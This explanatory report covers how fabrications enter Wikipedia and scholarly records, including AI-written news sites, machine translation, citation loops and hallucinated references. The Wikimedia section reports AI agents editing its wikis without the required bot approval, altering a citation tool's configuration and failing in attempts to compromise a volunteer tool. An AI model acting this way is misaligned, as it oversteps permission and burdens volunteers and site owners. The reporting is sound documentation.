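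A fabrication survives 140 times as long with one weekly watcher as with twenty daily ones. Small wikis tend to have fewer watchers, each with less reason to look. An extra volunteer makes little difference to a wiki that already has twenty, but matters a great deal on an abandoned wiki, where nobody else would catch a fabrication.

The model overstates how well large wikis catch errors because it assumes that watchers make independent mistakes. Twenty people who skim a sentence and see a tidy footnote may all accept it for the same reason. If nobody opens the source, *p* is close to zero for a failed verification, however many people are watching. The model also assumes that people keep looking at an edit as it gets older, but new edits soon drop off the list of recent changes, and the human hoaxes on Wikipedia became harder to remove with age.

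Readers don't count as watchers here, because Wikipedia's human hoaxes came down only slightly sooner when they had heavy traffic.

The formula also leaves out the time it takes to remove what people have flagged. When entries arrive faster than volunteers can delete them, the backlog grows and flagged pages stay up longer. English Wikipedia had well over a thousand possible patrollers to share this work, whereas DSEWiki had one moderator with a few free minutes in the evening. An agent that posts quickly can therefore overwhelm a small wiki with a volume of entries that a large one could easily handle.

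### What Wikimedia found on its own sites

After news that AI agents had misused other people's websites, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, looked for similar activity on its own sites. It published the results on 5 October 2026 in a statement that Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes at length. The Foundation found edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated, and published a list of them. Nobody had sought the community approval that Wikipedia requires for bots.

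Almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, which general readers don't see. A few changed the configuration of a citation tool, and the Foundation considers those "potentially malicious". It also found failed attempts to compromise a note-taking tool it hosts for volunteers. Some agents wrote notes about their tasks in that tool, but the Foundation found no evidence that they used its systems to coordinate, or that anyone gained access to its systems or data.

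General readers did not see these edits because the agents made them in sandboxes. A sandbox edit still goes live at once like any other, and anyone who knows where to look can read it. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, says the edits "were not published", which could give the mistaken impression that Wikipedia's software or editors had held them back. The Foundation reported no invented encyclopaedia articles, so this is another case in which agents wrote to a record without permission but there is no sign that they misled its readers.

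A sandbox is also one of the places on Wikipedia where an odd edit is least likely to attract attention, since people use sandboxes to try things out. Even a wiki with thousands of active editors has pages that hardly anyone watches. The Foundation linked these edits to OpenAI only after it searched for them, and it complained of "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity".

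Most of the Foundation's statement on costs is about traffic. The agents made millions of automated requests for data and hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, the Foundation's database of structured facts. The Foundation said this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the query service in May. In 2025 it had already reported that bots had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024.

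The Foundation argued that AI companies do too little to secure their systems and that the burden falls on "everyone else, including smaller organizations". It asked that agents at least be easy for non-profit site owners to identify, so the owners can choose how to deal with them. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

DSEWiki supports this complaint much better than the Foundation's own case does. A few sandbox tests take almost no work to undo, and the Foundation's main burden was finding out where they had come from. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to review records of what its agents did, but that money pays for the company's own investigation. The volunteer who deleted the pages on DSEWiki was unpaid, and when Leitner spoke to Reuters, nobody from OpenAI had written to him.

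### Wikipedias in small languages

Even a wiki with watchers may have nobody able to judge its content, as has happened in some of Wikipedia's smaller language editions. The problem there is machine-translated text that people post, rather than text posted by agents acting alone.

Wikipedia has editions in more than 340 languages. In September 2025, MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reported that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained uncorrected machine translation.

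Neither figure is an error rate, since a machine translation can be accurate and the African estimates come from volunteers' impressions, not a checked sample. But translation software tends to be worst in languages with little written text to train on, and a mistranslated number or name can become a claim that no source made. Someone has to read the article to catch such an error, and these editions may have only a handful of people who can.

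People who did not speak Greenlandic had published virtually every article in the Greenlandic edition. Kenneth Wehr, who looked after the edition and now teaches Greenlandic in Denmark, thought that perhaps one or two Greenlanders had ever contributed. Contributors who can't read Greenlandic can't check their own translations or each other's, however careful they are. In the formula, *p* is nearly zero for almost everyone involved, so recruiting more of the same contributors would add articles without making any of them more reliable.

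Korean Wikipedia also publishes translations faster than its editors can review them, but those editors can read both languages, and the software tags each translation, so they know which pages still need review. DSEWiki's moderator could delete new pages at a glance because almost all of them were suspect. A Greenlandic speaker, by contrast, would have to read each article, work out what it was meant to say, and then rewrite or delete it.

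Wehr eventually asked Wikimedia to close the Greenlandic edition, and Wikimedia agreed in 2025. Closure blocks new machine translations, along with articles by any Greenlandic speakers who might have wanted to contribute.

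## AI-written news sites cited as sources in French Wikipedia

A fabrication can also begin on an outside website and enter Wikipedia when an editor cites that site as a source. French Wikipedia has this problem with news sites whose articles come mostly from language models. People own these sites, though some publish automatically, and people probably add the footnotes. The evidence therefore concerns AI text that people publish, not AI agents that edit Wikipedia.

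Such a footnote can pass the check that exposed most of the bad ones in Wiki Education's audit, because the cited page exists and contains the claim. If an invented local news site reported that the Harrow Lane footbridge opened in 1911, a volunteer who opened the page would find the date there and accept the citation. The source itself is at fault, as in the much older problem of citation loops, where an editor cites a publication that took the claim from Wikipedia.

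### The Brazilian aardvark

One such loop began in July 2008, when Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. He wrote that it was also known as a Brazilian aardvark, a name he had made up. *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark* (Walsh, 2014) quotes Eric Randall's account in The New Yorker. Breves cited no source and assumed someone would notice this and flag the name for removal.

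About a year after Breves added the name "Brazilian aardvark" to Wikipedia's coati article, he searched for it and found it on hundreds of other websites about coatis. When a coati escaped in Buckinghamshire in February 2013, the Bucks Free Press ran the headline "Brazilian aardvark on the loose in Marlow", which Wiktionary's entry *Brazilian aardvark* lists among its examples of the term. The name also appeared in The Independent, the Daily Mail and books published by the universities of Chicago and Cambridge, according to Wikipedia's article *Brazilian aardvark*. Editors removed it from the coati article after Randall's piece came out on 19 May 2014, nearly six years after Breves had added it.

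By then the name was better sourced than many true statements on Wikipedia. The Signpost (2024) reports that new appearances of the "Brazilian aardvark" still sometimes start a discussion about whether the name belongs in the article. The editors who want to restore it have a point, because common use can make an invented name a real one.

Most claims can't become true in this way. Wikipedia's list of citogenesis incidents includes the case of the composer Ronnie Hazlehurst. An editor changed his biography to falsely credit him with "Reach", a hit for the pop group S Club 7. Several obituaries repeated the claim, and an editor then restored it to the article, citing one of the obituaries.

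### Why a loop outlasts the correction

A later editor who has never heard of Breves can find the name in a newspaper or book that repeated it and restore it to the article in good faith, this time citing that source. Anyone who wants to remove it again has to show that the source got the name from Wikipedia, which newspapers seldom disclose.

Wikipedia's own maintenance work can also lead to circular sourcing. Editors mark unsupported statements with a "citation needed" tag so that someone will look for a source. More than 604,000 pages had at least one of these tags in June 2025, according to *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (El Louadi, 2025). Someone who searches the web for a tagged statement may well find a page that copied it from Wikipedia.

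The best test for a citation loop is to compare dates. The page history shows when a claim entered Wikipedia, and if no outside source had it earlier, it probably began there. The coati's nickname clearly fails this test, since nobody seems to have used the phrase online before July 2008. But the test takes time, and an editor has to suspect the claim before trying it.

Errors of this kind can last for decades even without a hoaxer or the internet. El Louadi retells the story of "Dr. O. Uplavici", whom medical writers cited for about 50 years. In 1887 the physician Jaroslav Hlava published an article in Czech titled *O Uplavici*, which means "About Dysentery". A German journal's summary omitted Hlava's name and listed the title as the author. Other writers copied the mistake, and a catalogue of medical literature eventually added "Dr." to the supposed author's name. Although this was a chain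 of copies and not quite a loop, it also lasted because each writer trusted the one before. It ended in 1938, when the researcher Clifford Dobell traced the error's history.

### Next's list of AI-written news sites

In early 2024, Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist at the French online news outlet Next, began to get Google Alerts that led to news sites he had never heard of, and he discovered that their journalists did not exist. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) and other interviews and statements show how his list of such sites grew.

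| Date | Sites on the list |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 75 |
| September 2024 | More than 250 |
| December 2024 | More than 500 |
| Early 2025 | 1,000 |
| July 2025 | More than 4,000 |
| December 2025 | 8,900 |
| July 2026 | More than 15,000 |
| November 2026 | Nearly 20,000 |

The last figure comes from Truong (2026), in *IA et faux médias*, a joint statement by Next and Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France. These figures all count sites that Next has found, so they rise both when operators launch more sites and when Next gets better at finding them. Next offers a free browser extension that warns people when they visit a listed site, and its users have submitted more than 5,000 reports of other sites. One discovery can also lead to dozens more. Manach told Jordaan that fewer than 300 operators had launched over 75% of the sites, and that about 100 of them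 ran more than 20 sites each.

The definition has also varied. In December 2025, *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) described the 8,900 sites as generated "wholly or partly" by AI, whereas the browser extension covers sites that are mostly AI-generated. A newspaper that uses a model to write its weather reports would meet only the first definition.

Most of the operators specialise in search engine optimisation, the business of getting pages to rank highly in search results. *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025) explains that they earn money from advertisements, or by linking to other sites to raise those sites' rankings. Many try to get their articles into Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles on Android phones and in Google's apps.

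By April 2026, nearly 40% of the French population was visiting at least one of the 250 most popular AI-written news sites in a month, up from about 25% in October 2025. Krug and Manach found that in 77% of visits, the previous site the person had opened was Google. A Wikipedia editor looking for a source is likely to start on Google too. Google told Waugh that it keeps the vast majority of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. Manach, however, found that almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites Discover recommended most in the summer of 2025 were AI-generated. Both statements could be true, because Google was describing the share of such content it blocks, and Manach the share of recommended sites that are AI-generated.

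### How Next identifies a site

Manach does not use AI-text detectors because he thinks they produce too many false positives and false negatives. He looks mainly at the information around the articles and makes his own judgment once several clues point to the same conclusion. He checks how many articles each author publishes, at what hours, and whether there is any trace of that person elsewhere. He once saw 500 articles published in a day under a single journalist's name. He also checks the legal notice to see who publishes the site and whether the publisher is a real media company.

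He then looks for other sites with the same registered owner or the same advertising ID, the code an advertising network uses to identify whom to pay. He examines the prose only in his last check, looking for heavy formatting, lists of frequently asked questions and a chatbot's tone. Some operators now create LinkedIn profiles for their invented journalists, so a single clue is weak evidence.

The American company NewsGuard also tracks such sites, but starts with automated detection. According to The Decoder, Pangram's detector flags sites with a lot of AI text, and human analysts then remove the false positives. NewsGuard lists a site only if it also fails to disclose its use of AI and looks as if journalists wrote it. By July 2026 it had listed 3,749 sites in 16 languages, about a quarter of the number Manach had found in French alone. NewsGuard's stricter definition may explain part of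 the gap.

Acrimed's *« Sites d'actu » générés par IA* quotes the legal notice of one French local news site, which states that a computer program writes the articles, that nobody reviews them before publication and that they may contain errors. Under the rule on disclosure, NewsGuard might leave such a site off its list because of that notice, but Wikipedia editors should avoid the site for the same reason.

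### The check of 800 sites

In 2025 Next gave Wikipedia's editors a list of just over 800 AI-generated sites that Wikipedia cited, so they could decide whether each was an acceptable source. Truong reports that these checks found no site that Next had listed wrongly.

This is good evidence that Manach's method is careful. If editors checked all 800 sites and found no mistakes, the true error rate for sites like these is probably below 0.4% (a common rule of thumb divides 3 by the number checked). At that rate, fewer than 80 of the 20,000 sites now on the list would be there by mistake.

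But the 800 were not a random sample of today's list, which is many times longer than it was in early 2025. The editors also had to decide whether a site was fit to cite, and a site can be unfit even if it doesn't use AI. The check covered only sites already on the list, so it could not show how many AI-written sites Next had missed.

### More than 30,000 references

LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), a notice from a French research information service, gives a newer and much larger count of more than 30,000 references and footnotes, which point to 2,187 of the roughly 20,000 listed sites. About one listed site in nine is therefore cited in Wikipedia, with an average of 14 references each.

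The notice gives the count for "Wikipédia" without naming a language edition. Most of the references are probably in the French edition, because the sites are in French and the editors who discussed the earlier list work there, but the total may include other editions. The notice also does not specify whether the count excludes talk pages and drafts, which can contain links to bad sources too, sometimes because an editor is warning others about them.

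French Wikipedia has well over two million articles, so even if each of the 30,000 references were in a different article, they would affect at most about 1.5% of them. The number of cited sites has risen from about 800 to 2,187 since 2025, but Next's list grew over the same period, so the rise doesn't show that editors have become less careful.

The count also does not measure how many claims are false, because many of the sites copy or paraphrase real journalism. When Manach and his students examined the first 75 or so sites, they found that at least a quarter consisted of plagiarised news articles. More than 40 French media organisations took legal action against one site that was copying about 6,000 articles a day. A claim taken from such a page may be accurate, and an editor can fix the footnote by citing the original article.

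Waugh reports that some sites once employed journalists and later replaced them with AI without telling readers. A footnote from 2016 may therefore cite a reporter's properly researched article on a site that Next added to its list nine years later. The total of 30,000 does not separate these references from the rest, so an editor has to check whether a journalist or AI wrote each cited article.

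| What the cited page is | What that means for the claim | What an editor can do |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a real news article | Probably as accurate as the original | Cite the original |
| An AI paraphrase of a real article | The main facts may be right, but details may have changed | Compare it with the original |
| A story the model invented | False, unless right by luck | Remove the claim |
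| A journalist's article from before the site switched to AI | As reliable as the site was then | Check the date and keep the reference if it is sound |
| A rewrite of Wikipedia's own article | Unsupported, because this is a citation loop | Look for a source older than the Wikipedia text |

Somebody could estimate how many of the claims are false by sorting a random sample of, say, 400 of the 30,000 references into these five groups. That would give each group's share to within about five percentage points.

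The count also misses any false claim that reached Wikipedia through a better-known source. Human journalists have repeated some of these sites' inventions, including a story that cars more than ten years old would soon need a technical inspection every year. If a Wikipedia editor cites a real newspaper that repeated the story, the search does not find the reference because it does not point to a listed site.

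### The claims most at risk

An AI-written page is most dangerous when it is the only source for a claim. An AI-written report of a national election result does little harm, because an editor who checks any of the hundreds of other reports will notice a mistake.

Local news is especially vulnerable to fabrication. Acrimed notes that job cuts and concentrated ownership had already weakened France's local press when automated local news sites began to appear across the country. If a town's newspaper has closed, there may be no other account against which to check an invented claim about its mayor or a local bridge.

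Recent events are also risky, because an operator can publish within minutes while books take years. Details such as dates, sums of money and job titles are risky too, because a paraphrase can change them without making the story look wrong. An editor who knows that the event happened may not think to check them.

The sites' wilder stories probably threaten Wikipedia less than their plausible ones. Discover recommended articles about a 25,000-year-old pyramid under a mountain and a giant dodo-like predator beneath the Antarctic ice, but an editor is likely to question either one. False announcements about public policy are easier to believe, such as the claim that banknotes would cease to exist in France from October 2025. Manach also found invented reports that certain hypermarkets sold carcinogenic meat and rotten food washed with bleach. A claim like that could do real damage while it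 remained in a company's Wikipedia article.

Looking for a second source does not always help. Manach has seen operators publish several versions of the same story to improve their chances of being recommended. An editor who finds a claim on five sites may reasonably think five newsrooms confirmed it, even if one person owns all five. In 2008, Breves's joke took about a year to reach hundreds of websites, but an operator with a language model and a network of sites could spread a claim that widely in a day.

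### Cleaning up and blocking

On 12 November 2026, Wikimédia France and Next announced a partnership to protect Wikipedia with a "targeted" moderation tool. According to LaLIST, the aims are to clean up existing references and block future false sources "at the root".

Cleanup is slow because the references vary so much. If each one took ten minutes to check, all 30,000 would take 5,000 hours. In December 2026, volunteers are working through 31 sites, one a day. At that pace, all 2,187 sites would take about six years. Volunteers could remove many more references early on by starting with the most-cited sites.

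Software could delete every reference to a listed site in an afternoon, but it would also delete good references and leave many true sentences without a source. Editors would mark those sentences "citation needed", and someone searching for a new source might find another AI-written site.

Blocking happens earlier, when an editor tries to save a page. Wikipedia's software can already refuse an edit that links to a listed site, or let it through with a warning or a tag that other editors can see. Refusal makes sense for a site that has never employed a journalist, but a warning is better for a former newspaper, whose older articles may still be good sources. The many editors who didn't know what they were citing also learn from a warning, though someone promoting a site can ignore it.

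### Why a list of banned sites lags behind

Wikipedia's editors have long kept lists of sources to avoid, and patrollers watch for banned ones such as the Daily Mail. This works fairly well for newspapers, which keep the same name and web address for decades. A ban on the Daily Mail would have excluded one of the publications that repeated Breves's joke, but not The Independent or the university presses.

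Operators of AI-written sites have no such attachment to a name. Manach told Waugh that they often move to new addresses when somebody exposes them, and that he kept his full list secret for this reason. Wikipedia's editors normally work in public, so a block list they can all read would also show operators which addresses to abandon. Next's browser extension has the same weakness, because an operator can install it and visit their own site.

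New sites cost very little to create. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a network that DoubleVerify, a company that checks online advertising, traced to a set of reusable prompts the operators had left exposed in the sites' code. These sites showed slideshows to attract advertising money and did not pose as newspapers, but the same method would work for news.

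Even a well-run list always lags behind the launch of new sites. Next's list grew by nearly 5,000 sites between mid-July and mid-November 2026, or about 40 a day. Suppose operators launch 40 sites a day and each takes 60 days to get onto the list. About 2,400 working sites would be missing from it at any moment. Cutting the delay to 30 days would still leave 1,200 missing, and editors could cite any of them without getting a warning.

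A list of operators might keep up with new sites better than a list of sites. Fewer than 300 operators launched most of the sites that Manach had found by July 2026, so software could look up a new site's registered owner and advertising ID and warn editors if either matched a known operator. This could catch a site on its first day, before anyone had read its articles. An operator could evade the check with a new company name and advertising account, but that is more trouble than registering another web address.

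## References to scientific papers that do not exist

A scientific paper may cite an article that a language model made up. Bibliographic databases then copy the false reference along with the rest of the paper's reference list. The evidence here concerns papers that people submit under their own names after using AI to write or format them, not papers that AI agents publish on their own.

### An audit of 111 million references

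In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The rest were a random 10% sample of PubMed Central, which holds peer-reviewed journal articles.

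The researchers judged each reference by its title. A program searched for the titles in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two free indexes of scholarly works, and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed unmatched references that were unlikely to be academic works, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. Correcting titles that the software had misread reduced it to 1.54%. The researchers searched Google Scholar for the rest and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

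The references left over were unmatched, but not necessarily invented. Researchers were citing obscure works and misspelling titles long before ChatGPT. The unmatched rate was fairly steady until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as ordinary error and attributed only the later excess to language models. They used a regression, but the idea is a subtraction:

estimated rate of non-existent references = unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before language models.

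If, for example, 1.0% of references matched nothing in 2021 and 1.4% match nothing now, an estimated 0.4% are invented. This method estimates how many references in a whole collection are invented but can't show which ones.

| Collection | Estimated share of references that don't exist, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
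| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues used these trends to project 146,932 "hallucinated citations" for 2025 across the four collections. The last few digits mean little because the data end in August. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, by far the largest source, but SSRN's rate is about seven times as high.

The subtraction cancels any matching error that stayed constant over the years, but not one that grew. Computer scientists now cite many blog posts and model cards (documents that describe a released AI model), which scholarly indexes often leave out. If the cleaning step missed some of these, the arXiv figure would be too high. That is unlikely to explain the rise in biology and medicine, where such sources are much rarer.

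Two smaller studies that checked suspicious references by hand support the overall picture. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined papers from three conferences on language processing. The share with at least one apparently non-existent reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025, according to Naddaf and Quill (2026). Their article for Nature, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describes a check of more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers. Software ranked the publications by risk, and Nature's reporters looked up the references in the 100 most suspicious. They found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. If 65 in the full sample of more than 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 contain such references. This estimate counts publications, whereas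 Zhao and colleagues counted references, so the two totals can't be compared directly.

All these figures describe 2025 or earlier, and newer models may invent fewer references. The headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for 28 November suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Even if that is right, the invented references already in print will remain until somebody removes them.

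### Who cites them and who gets the credit

Rates of non-existent references were highest in the social sciences and computer science. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more of these references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers.

Most of the affected papers had only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. An author who pastes in a chatbot's list of sources probably gets mostly real ones, so a reader who checks two or three may find nothing wrong.

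Zhao and colleagues compared each affected paper's last-named author, who in many fields is the senior one, with authors of similar papers. Before 2023, the last-named authors on affected papers had published 62% less on arXiv, 73% less on SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central than the comparison authors. By 2025 they had caught up. Rates of nonexistent references were also higher in papers by one person or a small team. Less experienced authors may use AI more, but they also know fewer of the works in their field, so they are less likely to notice an invented title.

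Names in non-existent references were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match any researcher's profile. When a name did match, the researcher was usually well established, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named in real references from the same month and field. Male names were also somewhat over-represented. A program that writes likely continuations would be expected to produce this pattern, since prominent names appear most often in its training text. The real references in the same papers were also skewed towards prominent researchers, so non-existent references may be a small part of AI's effect on who gets cited.

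### What moderators and journals removed

Volunteer moderators, helped by software, screen new papers on arXiv but don't systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 papers that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected papers did not exist, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators were evidently rejecting many of the worst papers for other faults, but 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv were in papers they accepted.

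Journals did no better at removing non-existent references from the papers they accepted. The researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, checked the published versions in PubMed Central, and estimated that 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there. The figure may be a little high, because some of the unmatched works may be real but missing from every index, and a journal would rightly leave those in. The most influential tenth of journals had the lowest rate and the least influential tenth had the highest, but there was no clear trend in between.

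Grounded AI, which supplied the software for Nature's check, has a more favourable view of publishers. Its chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that the software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. Both findings can be right, because the bioRxiv comparison includes only papers that a journal eventually published. Journals may reject many careless papers and still rarely correct the reference lists of the ones they accept.

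### How an invented article gets an index entry

In December 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher and journal editor at the University of Edinburgh, received a submission that cited a 2021 article attributed to him, "Education governance and datafication". He had written about all three subjects and had published in the journal named, but he had not written that article. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) recounts that a web search found the same title with a different journal and year, and with Nelli Piattoeva, a real former co-author of his, added as an author.

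The librarian Aaron Tay had also traced the version with both names. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) found that this nonexistent article had its own entry in Google Scholar and 43 citations.

1. A paper cites the article, whether a language model invented it or a person garbled a real reference.
2. Google Scholar's software reads the paper's reference list and tries to match each item to a work it already holds.
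3. When it finds no match, it may create an entry from the reference alone, labelled "CITATION", with no abstract and usually no link to a text. This is useful for real works that exist only in print. Tay suspects that several papers have to cite a work before it gets an entry.
4. Other papers that cite the same title add to the entry's citation count. Library catalogues and reference managers can copy the entry, and some of them present it as a work that readers can order.
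5. A later author searches for the title, sees an entry with dozens of citations, and cites it too.

A chatbot can make the same mistake as the author in the last step. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article, it replied that the article existed and pointed to a page from another journal that had only cited it. As in Wikipedia's citation loops, a repetition of the error was used as evidence for it. The paid version sometimes recognised the fake because it found a social media post by the supposed authors.

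Nobody knows who cited the article first. Some papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so a person may have created the reference by mixing up two real works. But Tay notes that these papers come from poor sources whose dates may be wrong. A later study of the case, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, concluded that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Two people who ask a chatbot about the same subject can get nearly the same invention, which may explain why the title kept appearing with different details.

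Some indexes do not create such entries. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show only references they can match to a work in their databases. But if their software accepts loose matches, it may attach an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title and raise that paper's citation count.

Zhao and colleagues found a steep rise since 2024 in references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as works other papers have cited. These entries also make the problem harder to count. The last step of Zhao and colleagues' check accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so it would probably have accepted Williamson's article as real.

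### How a reference checker works

A reference checker is a program that looks up each item in a reference list and reports whether the work seems to exist. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes a free one that searches Crossref first and turns to Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex if the result is missing or doubtful. It compares titles by counting the single-letter changes needed to turn one into the other:

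similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer title).

Suppose the imaginary *Journal of County Engineering* had published an article called "Early Concrete Bridges", and a chatbot cited it as "Early Concrete Footbridges". The longer title has 24 letters, ignoring spaces, and the two titles differ by the four letters of "foot", so their similarity is 1 − 4/24, or about 83%.

The program then compares the authors. If the titles are more than 80% alike but fewer than 90% of the authors match, it subtracts half the difference between the author score and 100. Before further deductions for each specific mismatch, the footbridge reference would score 83 − 50 = 33 out of 100 with none of the authors right, and a reference with a perfect title and one of its two authors wrong would score 75. The program also flags author names that only some of the databases list for an article.

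Some checkers also look up the reference's DOI and compare the cited title with the one registered under it, which catches a DOI that belongs to another paper. None of these checks would catch a real paper that doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

### When real papers look invented

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter posted an audit of 50 papers that survey research on language models, and concluded that 17% of their citations did not lead to an existing work. After a reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's other numbers, İlter re-examined the data and found that the audit's own software had caused most of these failures. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew the 17% figure and replaced it with 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references out of 9,012.

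The first audit had read the references from PDF files, where spaces between words can disappear. When a correct DOI ran into the next word, the program looked up both as one identifier, and the lookup failed. The program had also treated pieces of tables and captions as references. Of the 939 citations it had called phantoms, the second audit automatically confirmed 652 as real works and could find no corresponding reference for 208. None of the 13 fabrications was among the 939, and nine of them were in papers from which the first audit had failed to extract any citations.

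For the second audit, İlter read the references from the files in which the authors had typed them. This removed most of the damage, but 326 references still needed checking by hand. The largest group, 189, were real works that the software had failed to match properly, some because their titles had changed since the first version. Another 79 were blog posts, technical reports, theses and similar material outside the main indexes. A further 19 were scholarly works that the indexes didn't list, and 18 had entries that the software had damaged. Reporting all of these as "not found" would wrongly imply that the authors had made up their sources.

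Most of the 13 fabrications were hard for software to recognise. Nine were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One cited a well-known 2023 paper, "Self-Refine", with its correct arXiv number but invented authors and extra words in the title. Looking up the number would seem to confirm the reference. İlter's automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine.

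İlter found 11 of the 13 fabrications in two papers and concluded that they cluster, while Zhao and colleagues found that they are thinly spread. These findings may be compatible, because even the worst paper in the re-audit had seven fabrications among 336 references, or about 2%, and would count as lightly affected in Zhao and colleagues' study. The re-audit covers only one narrow kind of paper, and İlter alone reviewed the verdicts, which an AI assistant had drafted. Still, it shows that a software fault can easily be mistaken for a widespread problem in the literature.

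### How often a flag is right

Two of these efforts recorded both what software had flagged and what people then confirmed.

| Check | Flagged | Confirmed by hand | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature and Grounded AI | 100 papers | 65 papers | 65% |
| İlter, first automatic pass | 49 references | 5 references | 10% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the two methods, because Nature's reporters checked only the papers with the highest risk scores and counted a paper if even one reference was invalid. Of the other 35 papers in Nature's check, 22 had references that proved genuine and 13 remained unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in other languages. In both checks, a large share of the flags were wrong or unproven, so a flag justifies a manual check but not a penalty. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which covers research on the teaching of computing, likewise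 didn't treat a failed match as proof. It counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no such publication and some of the reference's details were verifiably false.

A checker can also miss fabrications. İlter's first pass flagged 5 of the 13 as probable fabrications and classified the other 8 as partial matches to real works.

Preventing an invented reference is easier than finding one later. In some academic search tools, the model produces only a code for each document it has retrieved, and ordinary software checks the code and fills in the author, title and journal from the database. Tay tested 100 references from tools of this general type and found that the tools almost never invent a reference, though they can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't make.

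General chatbots are less reliable, even with web search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web links that ten AI systems gave as sources. Between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large public archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. The researchers then gave three newer models a tool for testing links before they answered, and the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. A much smaller model used the same tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

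### Penalties for authors

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for papers with clear signs that nobody checked a language model's output. All the listed authors lose the right to submit for a year, according to the blog Economist Writing Every Day. After that, arXiv will take their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Dietterich said that everyone who signs a paper "takes full responsibility for all its contents", however the contents were produced (quoted in FlowingData, 2026).

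The rule requires "incontrovertible evidence", a threshold that Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, still described in July 2026. The examples in CERN Courier (2026) include references to papers that don't exist and leftover chatbot remarks, such as one telling the author to insert genuine results. Software flags suspect papers, and readers can report those it misses.

A high threshold makes sense when so many automatic flags are wrong, but many offenders will go unpunished because a chimeric reference can look like an author's slip. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The ban's most useful feature may be that it punishes every author, which gives senior co-authors a reason to check the references a student has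 supplied. This is also harsh on a co-author who contributed one chart and never saw the reference list.

Conferences can catch fabricated references before a paper is published. For the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning meeting, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for checking by hand. About 1,000 submissions had at least one flag. The organisers told Naddaf and Quill that they had rejected every paper found to have hallucinated references, but would not say how many.

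Publishers' rules vary. Springer Nature withdraws a submission that cites nonexistent papers. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject one, or allow a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal for Taylor & Francis, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 for fake references and doesn't let those authors resubmit the work.

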